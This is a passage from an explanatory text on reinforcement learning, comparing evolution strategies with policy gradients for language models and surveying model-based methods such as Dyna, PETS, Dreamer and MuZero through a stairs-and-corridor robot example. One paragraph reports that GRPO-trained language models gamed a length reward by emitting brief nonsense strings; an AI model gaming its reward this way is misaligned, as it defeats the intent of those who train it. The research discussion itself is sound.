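Perturbing the parameters means searching d dimensions, but the return reflects the effect of the whole perturbation. Although perturbing a single action is simpler, its effect on the return is mixed with the effects of everything that happens in the other H − 1 steps.

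Both effects appeared in experiments. Vemula and colleagues turned handwritten digit recognition into a one-step task, with a reward of 1 for the right digit and −1 for a wrong one, and trained a network of 21,840 parameters. REINFORCE did better than random search over parameters. They also trained small linear policies to move two simulated bodies, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, varying the horizon and giving both methods the same number of samples. Action-space search did better at short horizons, and parameter-space search did clearly better at longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tested.

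These are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't prove that a method is slower. The parameter-space bound doesn't depend on H partly because the analysis caps the total cost of an episode at a constant, however long the episode lasts. The action-space algorithm in the analysis perturbs a single action per episode, at a random step, which is cruder than REINFORCE with a good critic.

The comparison arose from a surprising result a year earlier, when Mania and colleagues trained linear policies for the standard simulated locomotion tasks by random search, with a few refinements such as dividing each update by the standard deviation of the recent returns. Although their method discarded most of what the oracle returned, it matched or exceeded the sample efficiency of the leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time and needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them.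 The result partly reflected the benchmarks, which turned out not to need neural networks. It also exposed a problem with how methods were evaluated, because performance varied widely over a hundred random seeds and papers typically reported fewer than ten.

### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tried evolution strategies on language models, although the parameter-space bound, read literally, rules them out. For a model with seven billion parameters, d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

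In each round, their algorithm makes 30 versions of the language model by adding random noise to every weight. Each version answers the training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, so that only the weights cause variation. The algorithm standardises the 30 scores, as GRPO does within a group of answers, and moves the weights by the average of the 30 noise vectors, each multiplied by its standardised score. The algorithm never differentiates the language model, which saves a good deal of memory.

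The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21.4 for GRPO, using the same number of evaluations. On the smallest model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO reached at most 0.5 per cent.

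*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce this lead. It compared the same evolution strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO on two language models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4 per cent and evolution strategies 53.0. Qiu, Gan and colleagues had reported 14.8 for GRPO and 37.3 for evolution strategies with the same model. GRPO's score nearly quadrupled between the two studies, which is better evidence of differences in tuning and test conditions than of the merits of the algorithms. Both studies support the claim that a search using only total scores can train billions of weights to roughly the standard of GRPO.

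Two studies from August 2026 found a more consistent difference in the range of answers that a language model can still produce after training. Both measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They ran the reinforcement learning themselves for the smaller models and used other groups' published versions for the larger ones. On school-level problems, evolution strategies usually drew level with reinforcement learning at k = 2 and led at higher k. Across three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies solved 84 problems it had previously got wrong and failed 24 it had previously got right. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the corresponding figures were 52 and 106.

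This team overlaps with that of the original paper, so the second study matters. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, work at other institutions and matched the two methods for computation. They found a trade-off. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four mathematics benchmarks:

| | One answer | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 77.4% |
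| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO was better at getting the first answer right, and evolution strategies were slightly better at getting at least one right answer in several attempts. In 15 of 18 further comparisons, GRPO training made the language model less likely to get at least one right answer, both in 16 attempts and in 32. Evolution strategies reduced single-answer accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.1 to 59.6 per cent.

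A likely explanation is that policy gradients vary the answers, while evolution strategies vary the weights. A policy gradient raises the probability of the particular answers that scored well, which takes probability from other answers, including correct but rare ones. An evolution strategy favours weights whose neighbours also score well, and such weights need not concentrate probability on a few answers. For the same reason, Qiu, Gan and colleagues expected evolution strategies to game the reward less. When they rewarded short answers without checking correctness, GRPO with a weak penalty or none sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense symbols, while evolution strategies did not. Averaging the reward over nearby weights could plausibly remove an exploit that works only for very particular weights. It would not correct for a grader that favours long answers in general, because nearby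 weights would benefit too.

Researchers disagree about whether training with evolution strategies harms skills outside the training task. Abdi and colleagues found that when such training continued past the point of improvement, accuracy on an unrelated commonsense test fell by about 10 per cent from its best level, while under GRPO it stayed stable. They attribute the drop to the size of the changes to the weights. Ba and colleagues measured changes 41 to 44 times as large as under GRPO, but found that skills outside the training task generally survived. They suspect that the earlier result reflects overfitting to a training set of only 200 examples. That result also comes from one language model and one unrelated test, so it shows only that forgetting can happen.

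It remains unclear why 30 random directions are enough in a space with billions of dimensions. Ba and colleagues found that larger language models can be trained with fewer. At the last checkpoint, cutting the number of noisy versions from 64 to 16 reduced reward by 0.035 for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. They could also undo the small weight changes, which made up most of the total number, with little effect on the trained task. Both results suggest that far fewer directions matter than there are weights. The bound of d²/ε³ does not reflect this, because it covers every function that satisfies its assumptions, including those in which all directions matter equally.

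A classical refinement in zeroth-order optimisation is to evaluate θ + μu and θ − μu and subtract the results, which is meant to cancel noise common to both. When a language model writes out its reasoning, a small change in the weights can alter an early token, after which the answers from the two sets of weights have little in common. Ba and colleagues saw no benefit from the subtraction on mathematics problems.

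Fine-tuning for a single final score is also the setting where a black-box optimiser ignores the least useful information. There are no intermediate rewards for a Bellman equation to use, and the transitions only append tokens to the text. The main information that GRPO uses and an evolution strategy doesn't is the derivative of the policy. The near-tie on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare on robots, games or long sequences of tool use, where intermediate states carry information.

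### A surrogate of the score

Black-box optimisers can have models too. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, a statistical approximation of the unknown function that is quick to evaluate, to the points evaluated so far. In policy search, as Sigaud and Stulp describe it, the optimiser starts with a probability distribution over possible functions from policy parameters to returns. Each trial narrows that distribution, most strongly near the parameters tested. The optimiser then picks the next parameters to try using an acquisition function, which balances a high predicted return against high uncertainty. The method needs very few trials when there are few parameters, but it works poorly with many, because choosing each new trial means searching the whole parameter space.

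Such an optimiser learns a model of the objective, which takes a complete policy and predicts its return. This doesn't make the optimiser model-based in the reinforcement learning sense, because the model contains no states or actions and can't be run forward from a given state to predict what happens next. Sigaud and Stulp accordingly list learning a model of the return and learning a model of the transition function as separate approaches.

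For the robot, a perfect surrogate is the line 6 − 7p, which gives the exact average return of every policy from "always take the corridor" to "always take the stairs". If padding on the floor reduces the penalty for a fall to 20, the true line becomes 6 + p, and the best policy changes from never taking the stairs to always taking them. One can't predict this change from the surrogate, because the −7 combines the chance of a fall, its penalty, the reward at the charger and the value of the corridor in a single number. One can calculate any policy's score from the transition probabilities and rewards, but can't recover them from the scores, since many different buildings share the line 6 − 7p.

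The distinction vanishes only in single-step tasks, where there is no later state to predict and the score of each action is all there is to know. This is why a language model's "reward model", which is a surrogate for a human judge, can look like a model of the environment when we treat a whole answer as one action.

Black-box search can also be combined with a world model. The last approach on Sigaud and Stulp's list is to learn the transition function, use it to generate artificial episodes, and run any of the other methods on those. An evolution strategy can then test its thousand noisy policies on simulated stairs, where falls use only computing time.

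## Learning a model of the environment and planning with it

Before a robot can practise on simulated stairs, it needs a model of them, and the data for that model has to come from real trips. Most model-based agents therefore work in a loop:

1. Act in the environment and record each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Fit the transition function, and often the reward function, to the record.
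3. Use the fitted model to predict what various actions would lead to.
4. Choose an action from those predictions, or train a policy on them.
5. Act, add the new steps to the record, and go back to step 2.

The agent looks ahead using a model that it learns from its own experience. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this experience makes the model more accurate in the parts of the environment that matter for the agent's decisions. It can also leave the model badly wrong about the other parts.

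### One round of the loop by counting

In a small environment, fitting a model only takes counting. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of each next state as a fraction:

P̂(s'|s,a) = (times that a in s led to s') / (times that the agent took a in s)

The estimated reward is the average of the rewards that the agent received for taking that action in that state.

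Suppose the robot starts with five trips by each route, and one of its five climbs ends in a fall. It estimates the risk on the landing at 0.2 and calculates

V̂(landing) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

The hall is worth 6, so the robot takes the corridor. This is the right choice, although the estimate for the stairs is 11 too low. The robot follows its plan, adds the trip to its record and refits its model. Every new trip goes through the corridor, so refitting never changes the 0.2.

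The error does no harm until something else changes. Suppose someone pads the floor, which reduces the penalty for a fall to 20. The robot still takes the probability of a fall from its counts, so it recalculates the value of the stairs as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and stays in the corridor, although the stairs are now worth 7.

With a resettable simulator, one can avoid the gap by testing every action equally often. The simplest algorithm in Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course samples every action in every state N times, counts the outcomes and plans as though their frequencies were the true probabilities. A robot in a real building has to choose which actions to try more often. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, makes this choice with an optimistic model, which assigns an action the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it K times in that state. Planning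 therefore leads the agent to actions it has tried too little. With K = 20, the robot would climb the stairs 20 times and have an 88 per cent chance of falling at least once. The basic formulas of Luo and colleagues instead give an untried action the lowest possible reward, which tends to keep the agent away from it.

Counting doesn't work when the states are camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Engineers instead train a neural network to predict the next state. The simplest method minimises the squared distance between the predicted state and the observed one, but this teaches the network to predict an average. For the landing, it would predict that the robot ends up nine tenths of the way from the foot of the stairs to the charger, which never happens. A network that outputs a probability distribution can represent chance, but the usual distribution, a single bell curve,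 would still fit two separate outcomes badly.

### Extra experience: Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the early 1990s, adds a model to an ordinary model-free learner. In its Q-learning version, the agent does three things after each real step:

1. It updates its Q table as usual.
2. It adds the step to its model.
3. It picks n state-action pairs that it has tried before, draws a next state and reward for each from the model, and applies the Q-learning update to these simulated steps as well.

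After two safe climbs and a fall, the Q-learning robot still valued the stairs at 5, and it needed a fourth climb to lower that value to −20.625. With Dyna, one simulated step from the start to the landing makes the same correction. Further simulated steps, in which the model predicts a fall from the landing one time in three, move the values of both the stairs and the landing towards −26.7 if the step size shrinks. Once trained, the robot chooses actions from its Q table and no longer needs the model.

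A model made of counts draws its next states from the record, so in this example Dyna hardly differs from experience replay. They differ more when the model is a neural network, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) gives two reasons. A network can generalise to steps the agent never took, and simulated rollouts can follow the agent's current policy, while the record contains the choices of older policies. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the method of *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), uses both advantages. It picks a real state from the record, runs the current policy from there for k steps in the model, and trains the policy on the simulated steps.

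### Re-planning at every step

An agent can also do without a policy and make a new plan before every action. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined it with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same task. Their algorithm, PETS, works roughly as follows:

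1. Train several networks on the record, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the next state.
2. Draw many candidate sequences of H actions, all starting from the present state.
3. For each sequence, run several simulated copies of the agent through the networks, drawing every next state at random, and average the predicted rewards.
4. Draw new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times.
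5. Perform only the first action of the best sequence, observe what really happens, and plan again from there.

Steps 2 to 4 are black-box optimisation, with a sequence of actions as the input and the predicted return as the output.

Discarding the rest of the plan lets the agent start each new plan from its actual state, so one plan's prediction errors don't carry over to the next. Errors still build up within a plan, which is a reason to keep H small. But if H is too small, the plan ends before anything important happens. A robot that looks one step ahead compares the landing with the hall, finds no reward in either, and has no basis for choosing.

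PETS, a model-based method from Chua and colleagues, matched the final performance of model-free algorithms on several benchmark tasks with far less experience. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than soft actor-critic, both model-free methods.

### Training a policy inside predicted rollouts

Planning before every action is slow, especially when the model has to predict video. Dreamer agents do the prediction during training instead. They compress each image into a short list of numbers and learn a model of how actions change that list. They then train an actor and a critic on sequences of these lists that the model predicts, so the trained actor can choose actions without a search.

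Around 2018, a few systems, among them PlaNet and one by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, first learned models accurate enough for planning from pixels. The first Dreamer followed in 2020. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, instead used a model that predicts only rewards, values and promising moves. Dreamer 3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Diamonds are a standard test because a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and make better tools before mining one. All the Dreamer 3 agents trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

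Dreamer 4 learned the task without playing at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it a fixed log of 2,541 hours of human play, with the video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress the video, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
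2. The second network also learned to predict the players' actions, which gave an initial policy, and to predict rewards for 20 tasks such as obtaining an iron pickaxe.
3. The policy practised in predicted rollouts that started from situations in the log. The predicted rewards served as feedback, and a critic estimated what would come after a rollout ended. The world model itself stayed fixed.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 real episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. An agent that imitated the same players, starting from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of episodes. The fairest comparison is with Dreamer 4's own policy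 after phase 2, which had the same world model but had not practised in it. That policy succeeded less often and took longer to reach each milestone, so the agent learned something from the predicted rollouts that it had not learned from imitation.

People also tried to carry out 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, with the model generating each frame in response to their key presses. They completed 14, but only 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, partly because that model added large structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

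### How small errors grow

A model that predicts one step at a time has to use its own predictions as input, which leads to compounding error. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and a rollout that has gone wrong never recovers, about 60 per cent of rollouts (0.99⁵⁰) are still intact after 50 steps and 37 per cent after 100.

The simulation lemma turns this into a limit on how wrong the model's values can be. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the first version in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest error in any predicted reward. For the transitions, add up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states, and let ε_T be the largest such sum for any state. Half of ε_T is then the probability that the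 model assigns to the wrong next states. For every policy and every state,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the true value and V̂ the value in the model. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it equals 100 steps. An error in the rewards counts once for each step in the horizon. An error in the transitions counts roughly with the square of the horizon, because it can happen at any step and can spoil all the rewards that come after it.

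Lobel and Parr show that this bound is often far too loose. The usual proof adds a fresh ε_T at each step, as though a rollout that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. They track instead how much of the predicted distribution over states still overlaps with the true one. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ is left. With ε_T = 0.02, this is the same 0.99ᵗ as above. Their bound is

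|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

At γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100. If the predicted rewards are exact, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Misplaced probability per step | Usual bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

This bound is the tightest these assumptions allow, because one pair of environments reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it moves with probability ε_T/2 per step to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Most prediction errors are milder. If a model places the robot a few centimetres too far to the left in the hall, the error has almost no effect on the return.

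For an agent that plans in a model, choosing a good policy matters more than estimating values accurately. The policy that is best in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the bound on the value error, because the model may overvalue the first policy and undervalue the second.

### Planning with fewer, longer steps

As plans get longer, prediction errors compound and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses both problems by planning at two levels. The planner uses a coarse model, which predicts far ahead in large steps, to choose a subgoal, then uses a finer model to find the individual actions that reach it.

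Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, use a coarse model that has no actions at all. Their system, ID-WM, works like this:

1. The coarse model takes the present state and some random noise, and generates a state that the agent could reach within 25 steps. Different noise gives a different reachable state.
2. The planner searches for a series of five noise inputs that leads from the present state to the goal, through a chain of subgoals.
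3. The fine model, which does take actions as input, is used in a second search for actions that lead to the first subgoal. The agent performs them and goes on to the next.
4. After the last subgoal, the agent makes a new chain from wherever it has ended up.

Both models learn from recorded movements without rewards, so the same models can serve for any goal. The hardest test was PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position and then has to stop at a given place itself. These are the success rates over 50 pairs of starting states and goals:

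| Method | Same goal every time | Random goals | Random goals, more varied training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded movements | 100% | 21% | 15% |
| Planning with the fine model alone | 19% | 21% | 10% |
| ID-WM | 100% | 77% | 100% |

Imitation does as well as ID-WM when the goal never changes, but planning is worth the extra computing time when the goal is new. ID-WM took 53 seconds of computing to reach a goal, compared with 17 for planning with the fine model alone and 6 for the fastest policy in the comparison.

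In a version that works from camera images, one-level planning fails abruptly as goals get further away. The fine model alone succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with goals 25 steps away, 16 per cent at 50 steps and none at 75. ID-WM, which uses the same fine model at its lower level, succeeded in 90, 60 and 50 per cent of trials at those distances. It succeeded in only 26 per cent of trials with random goals, so making long plans from images remains hard.

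Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure of one-level planning to compounding error rather than a lack of search, because tripling the number of times it could re-plan raised success on random goals only from 21 to 28 per cent. That is suggestive, but more re-planning doesn't make any single search more thorough. Within ID-WM, plans of 25 short subgoals succeeded in 6 per cent of trials, while plans of 5 long subgoals covering the same distance succeeded in 96 per cent. This comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the 5-subgoal plans have both fewer predictions that can go wrong and fewer choices to search.

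Luo and colleagues note that a multistep model, which predicts several steps at once, avoids feeding its own predictions back in. They add that each prediction may be less accurate, because what happens over many steps is more complicated than what happens in one.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose the robot's first ten climbs all succeed. With a 10 per cent risk of falling, this happens 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. In a model estimated from these counts, the landing always leads to the charger. The stairs are worth 10 in that model and the corridor 6, so the planner picks the stairs, and the robot averages 7 less reward per trip than it would by taking the corridor.

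This is model exploitation, and in the robot's case the loop eventually corrects it, but only after a real fall. If the robot falls on its eleventh climb, the refitted model has a fall risk of 1 in 11, the stairs are worth (10 × 10 − 100)/11 = 0, and the planner returns to the corridor.

A model-free robot with the same ten trips would also have climbed again. Planning makes such errors worse because the planner compares many options and chooses the one with the highest prediction. If the building had five equally dangerous staircases and the robot had climbed each ten times, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one had caused no accidents, and the planner would choose that one. Errors that make an option look worse than it is don't compensate, because the planner doesn't choose those options. Q-learning has a mild form of the same problem, since its target uses the highest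 value in the next state. But a planner can also combine predictions into sequences of actions that have never been tried, and two actions over twenty steps give about a million possible sequences.

Zhou and colleagues call planning "fundamentally adversarial" because a powerful search will find what they call wormholes, transitions that exist in the model but not in the environment. In a maze, a wormhole might be a predicted jump through a wall. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) point out in *ACID* that plans are usually scored only by how close the predicted final state is to the goal, so a plan can score well even if its intermediate steps are impossible to carry out. Their method infers the action that would have caused each predicted transition and lowers the plan's score if that action differs from the one in the plan.

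A model's accuracy on past data is only a limited guarantee that it will predict well under a new policy. The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the error for every state and action, which nobody can check in a large environment, whereas training reduces the average error on the collected data. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that starts from this average. It adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and this term remains even when the model fits the data perfectly. The guarantee therefore weakens as a planner moves further from past behaviour to improve on it.

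The choice of training data can introduce the same optimism. For phase 2 of Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues drew half of the recorded sequences from successful attempts at the tasks, to give the policy more to imitate. But they trained the world model's predictions only on the other, ordinary half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Likewise, a robot trained on a log missing most of its falls would learn that stairs are safe.

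### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep rollouts short. In the error bound that *When to Trust Your Model* gives for MBPO, the model term multiplies the one-step model error by k/(1 − γ), where k is the rollout length, so it grows in proportion to k instead of with the square of the horizon. Luo and colleagues report that studies often use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. The drawback is that the agent has to rely on a value function for everything beyond step k, and it can learn that function only from data whose reliability is already in doubt or from new experience. A fixed k is also too short in some states and too long in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* therefore estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

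Ensembles supply such an estimate. If several separately trained networks predict different results for an action, the data probably didn't determine which result is right, and a planner can treat the action more cautiously. Training and running five networks takes about five times the computation of one. A more serious limit is that disagreement can reveal sparse or contradictory data, but not a danger that is absent from the data. Suppose the robot builds each member of an ensemble from ten climbs drawn at random, with repeats, from its ten recorded ones. If one recorded climb ended in a fall, about 35 per cent of the members will have been trained without it, and the members' estimates of the risk will differ. If all ten were safe, every member will estimate the risk as zero.

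A penalty can keep the plan close to what the data supports. ID-WM penalises noise inputs larger than those usual in the coarse model's training, and Zhou and colleagues found that success rates were consistently higher with the penalty. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for moving away from a policy that imitates human players. That makes exploits less likely, but also makes it harder to discover a good strategy that no player used.

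The robot could penalise uncertainty by planning with the highest plausible risk of a fall. After ten safe climbs, a 95 per cent confidence bound puts that risk at up to 26 per cent. The stairs are then worth 10 − 110 × 0.26, or about −18, so the robot takes the corridor. A limit on the predicted chance of harm would have the same effect here, provided it used the 26 per cent bound rather than the estimate of zero.

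If the stairs really are safe, this caution keeps the robot off the better route. The robot would need 81 climbs without a fall before the bound dropped below 3.6 per cent, the point at which the stairs become worth taking. It will never make those climbs while it follows its own plan, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a log of other robots' trips.

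## Methods between the two, and tests that tell them apart

Dyna adds a learned model to an ordinary Q-learner, so it is partly model-free and partly model-based. Other algorithms are harder to classify. Some predict where the agent will end up but not the individual steps, and one of the best-known planners uses a model that doesn't have to predict recognisable states. Researchers use three criteria to separate the two families: whether the algorithm estimates the transition function, whether it needs much less memory than a full model would, and whether its behaviour adapts at once when a distant part of the environment changes. All three give the expected answers for plain Q-learning and for a planner that counts transitions, but each has problems with the algorithms in between.

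### Experience replay as a model

An agent with experience replay keeps its past steps in a buffer and repeatedly applies the Q-learning update to them. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, count this as planning, which they define as using extra computation, but no new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. If the agent looks up a state and action that are in the buffer, it gets back the reward and next state that followed, just as it would from an accurate deterministic model. Most researchers call DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing version of Q-learning, model-free, but it fits van Hasselt and colleagues' template for model-based algorithms if a replay buffer counts as a model.

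A replay buffer can't predict what follows a state it doesn't contain, so it fails Moerland and colleagues' condition that one can query a model at any state and action, in any order. They nevertheless describe replay buffers as a kind of tabular transition model and call the line between the two "thin".

If a model fits the recorded steps perfectly and the agent uses it only to regenerate those steps, the agent makes the same updates as it would with replay. An imperfect model used in this way should do no better. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games by comparing SimPLe, which trains its policy only on steps predicted by a neural network, with Rainbow, an improved DQN that uses replay. They changed a few of Rainbow's settings to suit small amounts of data. Both algorithms had about 100,000 real interactions per game. SimPLe drew 15.2 million steps from its model, and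 Rainbow replayed 3.2 million. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, finished about 25 per cent higher and scored higher in 17 of the 26 games.

A model can generalise to steps the agent never took, and it can also work backwards from a state to the states that lead to it. *Organizing Experience* (2018) finds models particularly useful for choosing which states to update, such as the predecessors of a state whose value has just changed. After a fall on the landing, a backward model would identify the start as the next state to update, whereas random replay might take a while to reach it.

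### The successor representation

Peter Dayan, co-author of the convergence proof for Q-learning, introduced the successor representation in 1993. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. Let r be the list of rewards for being in each state, and let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step under the current policy. The values of all states are then

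V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

where I is the identity matrix. As *Reward Bases* points out, this only moves the brackets, but it separates the rewards from everything else. M is the successor representation, and its entry M(s,s') is the expected discounted number of visits to s' after starting in s.

For the robot, it is convenient to give each action at the start its own row, and to treat the charger as two end states because the two routes earn different rewards. With γ = 1, the rows are:

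| | Landing | Hall | Charger by stairs | Fall | Charger by corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits after taking the stairs | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Visits after taking the corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | −100 | 6 |

Multiplying each row by the rewards gives −1 and 6, as before. If padding cuts the penalty for a fall to 20, the robot changes that one reward and calculates a new value of 7 for the stairs without climbing them again.

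The agent can learn M without estimating T. After a step from s to s', it moves row s of M a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is one visit to s plus γ times row s'. Q-learning uses the same kind of update, with rewards in place of visits. But an accurate M still determines T, the one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy. The infinite sum that defines M equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

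Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) review the successor representation and its generalisations, which engineers have built into artificial agents and neuroscientists have used to explain behaviour and brain activity.

### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero plans with a tree search, like AlphaZero, but has to learn its own substitute for the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

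1. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a probability for each possible action.

In training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence of real play, runs the dynamics function through five of its actions, and corrects the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities at every step. It never compares the hidden states with later observations or with the true state of the game.

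The aim is value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. Suppose that in a model of the robot's building, the landing always leads to a dead end with a reward of −1. This model is value-equivalent to the real landing, although it contains neither a charger nor a fall. MuZero's model would probably look much like this, since its dynamics function is deterministic and can't branch into two outcomes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Such a model is enough for choosing the corridor, but a person who inspected it for hazards would not find the fall.

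MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games, where model-free agents had led. To find out what the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned much more slowly and reached a far lower final score. On the other hand, a fully trained MuZero still played Atari well when it chose moves from its policy network alone, so the policy had apparently absorbed much of the benefit of the search. (Whether a network can come to plan internally without any such search is a separate question.)

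### Prediction as a side task

A model-free agent can also learn to make predictions that it never uses for planning. UNREAL, another DeepMind agent, trains its network on side tasks such as predicting the next reward, so the network learns more from the same experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues list it as model-free.

The side task could even be predicting the next state. Suppose the Q-learning robot has a neural network with two outputs, one for values and one for the next state, and training corrects both. The robot would have an accurate estimate of the risk on the stairs. But it would choose its route from the value output alone, and the algorithm would pass information from the predictions to the values only through the layers that the two outputs share.

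### Estimated transitions and memory

The first criterion, whether the algorithm estimates the transition function, misclassifies this two-output robot, which estimates the transitions but ignores them. We can fix this by also requiring the agent to use the estimate when it chooses actions or trains its policy. MuZero is a more serious problem for the criterion because it clearly plans, searching through predicted consequences before every move, but never has to estimate the probability of any real state. Moerland and colleagues handle this by putting value-equivalent models in a separate category, "implicit model-based" reinforcement learning.

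The memory criterion avoids such questions of interpretation because it only requires counting stored numbers. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, where the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, Jin and colleagues report that model-based algorithms need memory proportional to S²AH, while model-free ones need memory proportional to SAH. The criterion works well for tables, which Chen and colleagues study.

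The memory test can misclassify planners that use neural networks. PETS plans before every action, but its networks take up far less memory than a table of every possible transition would, so a literal reading of the test makes it model-free. Q-learning would count as model-free with a small replay buffer but model-based with an unlimited one, because the stored steps can eventually fill as much memory as the full transition table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that happens at 2.5 million steps if each step takes four numbers. The successor representation also counts as model-based, because with a row for each action in each state, it has exactly as many entries as the transition table.

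### When a distant part of the environment changes

The third criterion is purely behavioural. An agent learns a task, then discovers a change in one place without travelling there from its usual starting point. If it has a model and plans well, it should act on the discovery the next time it begins from that starting point.

Suppose several robots have learned the building thoroughly, so each assigns a value of −1 to the stairs and 6 to the corridor. Someone carries each robot to the hall and lets it walk to the charger from there until it has learned that the corridor's reward is now −5. Then the robot goes back to the start.

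- The planner recalculates. The corridor is now worth −5 and the stairs −1, so it takes the stairs.
- The successor-representation robot has the same rows as before and one new reward. Its corridor row gives 1 × (−5) = −5, so it takes the stairs too.
- The one-step Q-learner has lowered the value of the hall to −5, but its value for the corridor at the start is still 6. It takes the corridor.

With a step size of 0.5, the Q-learner's value for the corridor drops to 0.5 on the next trip and to −2.25 on the one after, and then the learner switches routes.

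Another test restores the original values and changes the landing instead. Someone installs a railing that prevents falls, and each robot, placed on the landing, learns that it now always reaches the charger. The stairs are now worth 10, and the planner works this out and climbs them. The successor-representation robot has corrected its row for the landing, but its row for the stairs still predicts 0.1 falls, which gives the stairs a value of −1, so it takes the corridor. The Q-learner also takes the corridor, because its value for the stairs is still −1 even though its value for the landing has risen to 10. This time the mistake persists, because both robots avoid the stairs and only climbing them would correct their estimates.

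| Robot | Corridor's reward falls to −5 | Railing on the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a model | Stairs | Stairs |
| Successor representation | Stairs | Corridor |
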